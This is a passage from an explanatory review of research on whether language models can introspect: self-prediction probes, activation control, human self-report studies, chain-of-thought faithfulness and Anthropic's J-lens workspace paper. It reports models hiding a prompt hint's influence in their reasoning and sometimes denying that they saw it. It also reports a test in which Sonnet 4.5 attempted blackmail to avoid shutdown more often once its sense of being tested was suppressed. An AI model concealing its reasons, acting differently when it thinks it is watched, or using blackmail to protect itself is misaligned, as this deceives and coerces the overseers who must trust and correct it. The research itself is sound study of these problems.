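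For labels based on principal components, these probes matched or beat Llama's own predictions with the same number of examples. For belief dominance, the probes received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "New York", with no sign that the prompt contained a false claim:

| Label to predict | Model itself | Input-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
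| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is. The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because the probes could learn from several hundred examples and the models from only 30. The comparison shows that the input contains enough information to do the task, but it doesn't show that the models used that information.

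In another control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction w. The resulting direction had no clear meaning, but a model with access to its activations could in principle still report it. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. This suggests that its original success depended on the meaning of the sentences. However, models might have access only to meaningful directions, and Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task could still demonstrate privileged access.

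Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report results that the probes don't fully explain. They picked 356 cases in which Gemma and Llama differed in belief dominance, and each model predicted its own levels better than the other's. Information that an outsider could get from the input should have helped equally with predicting either model. But in all these cases Gemma's values were extreme and Llama's were closer to zero, so a general tendency to guess extreme or moderate levels could have produced some of the advantage.

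Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation that represented the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma then predicted high dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Across both models, predictions moved by an average of 0.52 levels in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the researchers injected an unrelated belief. The predictions therefore depend on what the activations contain. Singh and colleagues reply that altering the representation of the names in the question would also affect a model that computed its answer from those names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede that ordinary processing could explain the result.

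Singh and colleagues raise a related objection to research on models trained to explain their own features. A model may do this better than an outsider simply because it already works with activations in that format.

### Controlling what cannot be seen in the text

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to *change* their activations to match a label. Models could do this, especially when they wrote the sentence themselves, but a model can raise a "morality" score just by writing about kindness. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence, and even that smaller effect might have come from the sentence the model had been preparing to write.

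Aoki and colleagues removed these clues. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. In some sessions they rewarded the opposite property, and in others they gave random scores. The probe's output for sentiment often rose whatever they rewarded, so a rise alone did not show that the model was controlling it.

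Sessions that rewarded opposite properties differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests. The effects were inconsistent and all smaller than half a standard deviation. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, while the larger Qwen3-32B accounted for only 6. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing such a hard test doesn't prove that models lack the ability.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) again lets the sentences vary, but sometimes has a different model write them. That model can still learn from the scores which sentences work, but it has no access to the activations that determine the scores. If a model did better with its own sentences than with another model's, the reason might be its access to its own activations. A model might also change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The paper tests for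 both and finds that models have limited control over their activations.

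## Can a model state the causes of its own decisions?

A model can predict its own answer correctly and still be wrong about why it gives that answer. People have this problem too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who explain their decisions usually haven't observed what produced them. They infer a plausible cause and report that.

### Stockings and detergent

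In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, interviewers showed 52 shoppers a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

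In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected this pair to bring the brand name Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

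People also named causes that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people rely on general theories about what causes what. For example, people reason that squalor is upsetting, so a description of it must have made the story more upsetting. Such theories are often true, so a person who applies one may well give the right reason without knowing what happened in their own mind.

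### The same reasons from onlookers

If this explanation is right, an onlooker who shares the theories should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the woman on four qualities, and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured each detail's true effect as the difference between the average ratings with and without it. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would affect their judgement of someone.

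| Quality | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' estimates | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where most people know which details ought to matter, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups did badly on the other qualities. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact values are unreliable. A later reanalysis found evidence that the participants did have some access to their own mental processes.

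Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Binder and colleagues applied much the same standard to language models by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

### Which cause should people have named?

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out the main objection to the stocking study, which Smith and Miller first raised in 1978. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair to the previous one unless the new pair seems worse. If the stockings are identical, the shopper will always choose the rightmost pair. The shopper would be correct to say that they judged by quality and to deny that they judged by position, which only determined the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare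 this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

This objection shows only that the shoppers' reasons may have been accurate, since the interviewers didn't ask how the shoppers had compared the pairs. A similar doubt applies to the detergent study. If the word pairs doubled the number of students who named Tide, about half of those who named it would have done so anyway, and their reasons may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cue. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects more broadly that sceptics ask people about the causes of a mental process, when introspection is about the process itself.

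When a language model makes a decision, however, users often care about the earlier cause. An accurate description of the last step won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether an applicant's name affected the model's recommendation.

Newer experiments also show that people can sometimes judge what drove their choices better than observers can. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They asked how heavily each person had weighed each feature, and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted the person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their average was about 0.63. For choices between films, the figures were 0.57 for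 the people choosing and about 0.32 for observers.

Unlike the shoppers, the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes also relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the average was still 0.75 when these people were excluded. People can therefore report some causes of their choices well, at least when they are paying attention and would expect those causes to matter.

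### How Claude adds two numbers

Language models can learn the same general theories from human writing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a textbook explanation that didn't match its own method.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two internal paths in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

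This description is partly right, since one path did combine the final digits. But the researchers found no step that carried a 1, and the description leaves out the rough estimate. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but it had to develop its own internal method for doing arithmetic, and nothing in training ensures that the two agree.

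This single example can't show how often such mistakes occur. Other models besides Claude also add in unusual ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add using the "Clock" algorithm, which combines the positions of the two numbers to find the position of their sum. A model trained on school textbooks would be unlikely to describe this method.

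### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike Claude's account of addition, this text comes before the answer and could help produce it, but it can still leave out an important influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, beginning with a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0.

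Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, they didn't mention the pattern and instead argued in detail for whichever option they had chosen. As with the stockings, position influenced the choice, but the explanation was about the merits of the options.

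In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a more direct test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave that answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls such omissions systematic and cites cases where reasoning models stated that they saw no hint in a question while using one to answer it.

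*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A hint might lead the model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed. If that argument then determined the answer, the chain of thought would correctly describe the last stage of the decision, as the shoppers may have done. It would still be incomplete, because a reader couldn't tell that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

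Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to disclose the causes that were critical to the answer, but not every internal computation. They argue that many researchers assume it discloses these causes. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used chain of thought. It classified 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, as depending on the written reasoning to describe the model's computation accurately.

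### Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the longest side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. An experimenter could stop the model halfway, change 13 to 16, and let it continue. If it then answered 33 cm, the written step would have caused the answer.

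An answer of 30 cm would be harder to interpret. The model might have computed the perimeter without using the written step, or it might have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues cite studies by Lanham and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models reached the right answer despite mistakes in their written steps. An answer that changes with the text is therefore stronger evidence than one that stays the same. Choosing problems that the model can't solve without writing anything down also helps, because the model then can't easily recover the missing step.

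A similar method can show how a hint exerts its influence. The experimenter collects one chain of thought that the model wrote with the hint in its prompt and one that it wrote without the hint, and cuts off both before they name an answer. They then give each text to the model with and without the hint. The table shows invented probabilities that the model gives the hinted answer:

| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning supplied | If the hint works through the text | If the text is a later account |
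|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Written with the hint | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No | Written without the hint | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No | Written with the hint | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The first two rows show only that the hint matters. The last two distinguish between the explanations because the hint and the text favour different answers. If the answer follows the text, the reasoning is part of the cause, even if it never mentions the hint. If the answer follows the hint, the model had in effect already decided, and the text only justified the decision. Results could also be mixed, since a hint can influence the answer both directly and through the text.

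The order in which a model writes its steps can also be misleading. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 as the answer. The model couldn't calculate this cosine directly. An attribution graph of its internal features suggested that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

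In this case the suggested answer produced the reasoning. The written 0.8 may still have helped to produce the final 4, because the model then multiplied it by 5. A test that changed only the text could therefore make the step look like an ordinary part of the calculation. An intervention on the model's activations was needed to show where the number came from. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

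### Describing a preference learned from examples

A model may explain a single answer unreliably even if it can describe its general tendencies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices without describing the choices as risky. Lindsey recounts that one model, when asked how it tended to choose between two lotteries, answered "risk-seeking". The model couldn't have read this description of itself in its training examples or the prompt.

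One word is a very coarse description, and a model could get it right for many reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked for numbers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute i, the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100. The character chose the option with the higher score,

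S = Σ ωᵢ oᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's value for attribute i on a common scale. Suppose, to simplify, that Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 80 × 0.2 − 30 × 0.9 = −11, and one with values of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 44, so Macbeth chooses the second.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the examples. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best fitted those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice as the character and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model couldn't look back at its earlier choices because none appeared in these conversations.

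| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights fitted to the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and weights fitted to its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the original model and weights fitted to the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row is a control for common sense, since a model could guess a positive weight for high ceilings just because most people like them. The weights were random, and the original models, which hadn't learned them, could hardly predict them. The trained models' reports must therefore depend on something they acquired in training.

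The reports were still far from precise. A correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). People did better in Morris and colleagues' study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated one correlation across all the characters. The people had also just made the choices they were describing.

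Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never learned. Before any training in self-report, the reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to how models normally make decisions, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models' own preferences probably follow common sense, so the models could have used common sense to guess their weights without introspecting.

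### Remembering a preference or observing a decision

These studies show that training a model to make certain choices can also enable it to describe them, but not how this happens. Lindsey argues that Betley and colleagues' result requires privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues more cautiously say that training on risky choices might have taught the models to call themselves risk-seeking as a side effect, and they allow for the same possibility in their own experiment. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the reported weights may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

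A person can know that they generally prefer quiet streets without noticing why they picked a particular apartment. The reports from Plunkett and colleagues' models may likewise have reflected only general preferences. The researchers prompted the models to imagine a choice but not to state one, so a model could have answered from memory without comparing any condos. The weights also summarise thousands of choices without identifying what decided any one of them, and they don't show that the model calculates a weighted sum. In Morris and colleagues' study, such a sum best fitted the choices of only 40% of people, while the others seemed to use shortcuts.

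The control in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is also weaker than an outside observer would be, because the original models had no information about the characters' choices. An observer who had seen all 5,000 new choices could have estimated the weights very well, which is how the researchers obtained them. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the models would need to beat an observer who had studied their choices, as people did in Morris and colleagues' study.

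Making choices and describing them seem to be separate skills. Plunkett and colleagues' models followed the intended preferences closely but reported their own weights much less accurately. A model could still learn both skills from the same examples without observing itself.

Lindsey also cites a version of the risk experiment in which Wang and colleagues taught the model to take risks using only a steering vector, leaving its weights unchanged. The model could still report the tendency, which Lindsey takes as a sign that such reports depend partly on an introspective mechanism. However, a vector that pushes a model towards risky choices might also push it directly towards words such as "risk" and "bold". The report would then be true and have an internal cause, but the model could produce it without representing its own tendency.

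Researchers could test whether the model is remembering its preferences or observing its decisions by changing how it makes a single decision. They could steer the model that had learned Macbeth's preferences to give ceiling height less weight than it did after training. They would check that its choice changed, then ask it to report its weights in the same conversation, without showing it the choice. The model should still report the old weight if it is recalling a stored preference, but a lower one if its report depends on the current decision. Steering that only made the model more likely to mention ceilings wouldn't explain a lower reported weight.

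## How much of a model's computation is available for report?

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools and left out the rough estimate it had used. Perhaps the model never held that estimate in a form it could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) that a language model can normally report, control and reason with only a small part of its internal state.

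The idea comes from *global workspace theory*, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel, and people can report a piece of information only once it enters a shared "workspace" that the other processes can read. For example, a person can say what they plan to cook, but not how they keep their balance at the stove. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

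### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to an activation affect a model's output, to find out which words the model is ready to output. Let hₗ(t) be the residual stream at layer l and token t. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at token t and, through attention, at later tokens. A *Jacobian* is a matrix of such effects, in which each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in hₗ(t) changes.

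The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what the model happens to be doing with the information in that prompt. To isolate what the model is generally disposed to say, they averaged over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)], with t′ ≥ t.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses this matrix to turn an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jₗh)).

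W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into scores for the next token, and norm is the rescaling it applies first. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Each token also has a direction in the residual stream, its J-lens vector, which is the matching row of WJₗ.

The logit lens uses the same formula without Jₗ and works well only near the end of the model. For one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but at earlier layers it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

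Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) uses the name "Michael Jordan" to explain the difference. A model that reads the name retrieves "basketball" straight away, although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". The J-lens can detect this because it includes effects on later words. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted it to the current token, it did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests.

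### The J-space and its size

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the *J-space* as all the points of the form

Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where the vᵢ are J-lens vectors, no aᵢ is negative, and only a small number of them, usually at most 25, are above zero. An algorithm searches for the combination closest to a given activation. This is the activation's J-space component, and whatever remains lies outside the J-space.

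In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. Together they explained at most 10% more of the variance in activations than the same number of random directions did. But a component that explains little variance can still have a large effect on what the model does.

The 25 vectors also don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared among the top 25 words in the J-lens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared at any moment across the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The model seems to have represented the category through many of its members. When the list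 switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

### Changing what the model reports

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". To test whether this representation influenced the answer or was only correlated with it, they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally strong "Rugby" component, and the model said "Rugby".

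A link between the J-lens and the model's words is unsurprising, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on words. A harder test is whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. They built concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Scaled to the same size, the two parts had very different effects:

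| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The remainder could still have had an indirect effect if later layers used it to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this route, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

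They found a similar pattern with injected thoughts. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the question, the model usually named lightning as the injected thought. However, they had already written the start of its reply, which said that it had detected something. The experiment therefore shows that the name comes from the J-space, but not how a model notices an injection.

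### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", along with "thoughts" and "imagery". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Nothing from either task appeared in the copied sentence.

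This control is weaker than it looks, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

Another experiment shows more clearly that instructions act on the J-space in particular. The model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine it was written in Python. The word "python" became more prominent in the J-lens, but the output of a linear probe for Python code, which ignored the J-space, hardly changed. Real Python code changed that output strongly.

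When the model failed to keep a forbidden concept out of its J-space, the word "damn" appeared there in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the version without assistant training. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials for the model and 17% for the version without assistant training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. If these words represent the failure, they would be the kind of second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense. Gurnee and colleagues call this reading speculative, because the instruction alone might have produced the words.

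### From "spider" to "ant"

The J-space also takes part in reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal and then recall its number of legs. It answered "8", and the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculated how much of each the activation h contained:

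c = V†h.

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two amounts that fit best. The program swaps these amounts, giving c′, and changes the activation to

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

Suppose the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" (these numbers are invented). The program swaps the two amounts by subtracting 4 v_spider and adding 4 v_ant, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the experiment, the program made this swap at every token and let the later layers run as usual. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

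In 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. The "spider" vector might instead already contain some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly, but then swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

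A single representation can also serve several purposes. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none about numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the J-lens vectors don't match.

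### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
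| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

All these tasks depend on the language, but the swap affected only those where the model had to name the language or apply it to a new question. The paper calls the other tasks *automatic*. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during every task, including the automatic ones. So even when a concept is in the J-space, only an intervention can show whether the model is using it.

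Sometimes the relevant information wasn't in the J-space. The model continued a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long and broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference to the line breaks. But when the model was asked how long the line was, the number appeared in its J-space and it answered "46", or "65" with the same swap.

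This experiment shows how an explanation could come from a different process than the behaviour it describes. Suppose a user asks the model why it ended a line where it did, and it replies, correctly, that the line had reached 46 characters. The swap changes the number the model states but not its line breaks, so the reply and the behaviour must depend on the information by partly separate routes. The reply would then lack what Atkinson and colleagues call grounding, because it wouldn't arise from the process that produced the line break. If the model couldn't bring the relevant information into its J-space, it might have to guess at a reason.

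Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the model could do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the strongest setting, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

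Removing part of the J-space also made the model's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical, whether the experience was its own or an imagined person's. The J-space therefore supports vivid descriptions of experience in general, so we can learn little from this result about whether the self-descriptions were accurate.

### Contents the model doesn't mention

Information can also be in the J-space without the model reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a choice it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected choice.

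In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before it replied. With the directions for these and similar words removed, the share of replies in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda warns that the intervention may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "test", which would have affected what it wrote next.

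### What the lens can miss

The 10% figure covers only what this lens finds, and a better method might find more. The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round this with a *template lens*, which averages activations from passages where a particular word is about to appear. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, they could use this lens to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" inside the model, which changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

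A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be part of a fact the model is recalling or a claim it has rejected.

The averaged Jacobian is a linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes and may be wrong for a particular prompt. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Nanda thinks these errors matter more when researchers change activations than when they read them, because removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept behind.

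The J-lens shows almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of the layers. Either these layers contain nothing the model could report, or they contain reportable information in a format the lens can't read.

### Outside commentaries and new experiments

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the result a landmark. They had also pointed out missing evidence in a draft of the paper, and Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response.

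Dehaene and Naccache first asked for evidence of *ignition*. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or doesn't, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

and varied α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with α. From about a third of the way through the model, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the result also suggests that the change at this depth is more than an artefact of the lens.

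Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 was a suspiciously large number of concepts, since human working memory holds about three or four items. The reply included the experiments with word lists and another in which the model had to hold two things in mind while copying a sentence. Two concepts often appeared at the same token, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely did. The answer reached the J-lens's top five words in 95% of trials when the sum was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept in mind.

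Following another of their suggestions, Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected how well the model named France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. The model apparently needs the concept in its J-space to avoid the obvious answer.

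Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between Claude and people. Claude lacks, for example, a body, lasting personal memories and activity that continues without input. They add that human introspection is limited too. They suggest that Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers may reflect a similar gap between a process and what the workspace contains, but say the evidence for this is still thin.

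In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single, unified workspace. The researchers selected J-lens vectors for their effects on future words, so the vectors might have wide influence through many unrelated mechanisms. The best evidence of a shared mechanism is a group of attention heads that copy J-space contents between tokens. Disabling these heads, which make up 1% of those in the middle layers, reduced reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads might carry only parts of the J-space. If there is no unified workspace, a model's success at reporting one kind of state would be weak evidence that it can report others.

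### Tests on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the Jacobian. For some two-step questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step on those questions is weaker than it is in Claude.

Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases. One meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. It often appeared at the end of a line of verse, shortly before "song" or "poem". Steering against such tokens made the model worse at working out the context. This preliminary result suggests that the J-space can hold information about what the model is doing with a text, as well as about the text's subject.

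The method needs little enough compute for others to try. *JLence* is a version written from scratch for four smaller Qwen and Gemma models, and it runs on a single Mac. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets users explore readouts from open models.

It is less clear how much the J-lens adds to reading a transcript. In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader describes using it to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a method based only on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance.

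## Can accurate self-report be trained?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text that people have written. If the text contains "I was thinking about the sea", training rewards the model for giving those words a high probability, whatever its activations represent. Later training usually rewards replies that raters prefer, and raters who can't inspect the activations can judge only whether a self-report sounds right. Neither stage compares the model's self-reports with its internal state.

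Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, concluded that self-reports from ordinary language models are unlikely to come from introspection, because a model can imitate what people have written about desires and consciousness. They proposed training models to introspect, and noted that others had already trained models to state how likely they were to answer a question correctly.

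Ordinary training can still produce some of this ability as a side effect, as preference training did for detecting injections. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use particular words, drawn at random from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its replies. It could then predict these words when asked, although its training included no questions about itself. This is weak evidence of introspection because the researchers allowed only the 50 words as answers, so a model that ignored the question and began its reply as trained would often have been right.

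### Learning from experiments on the model

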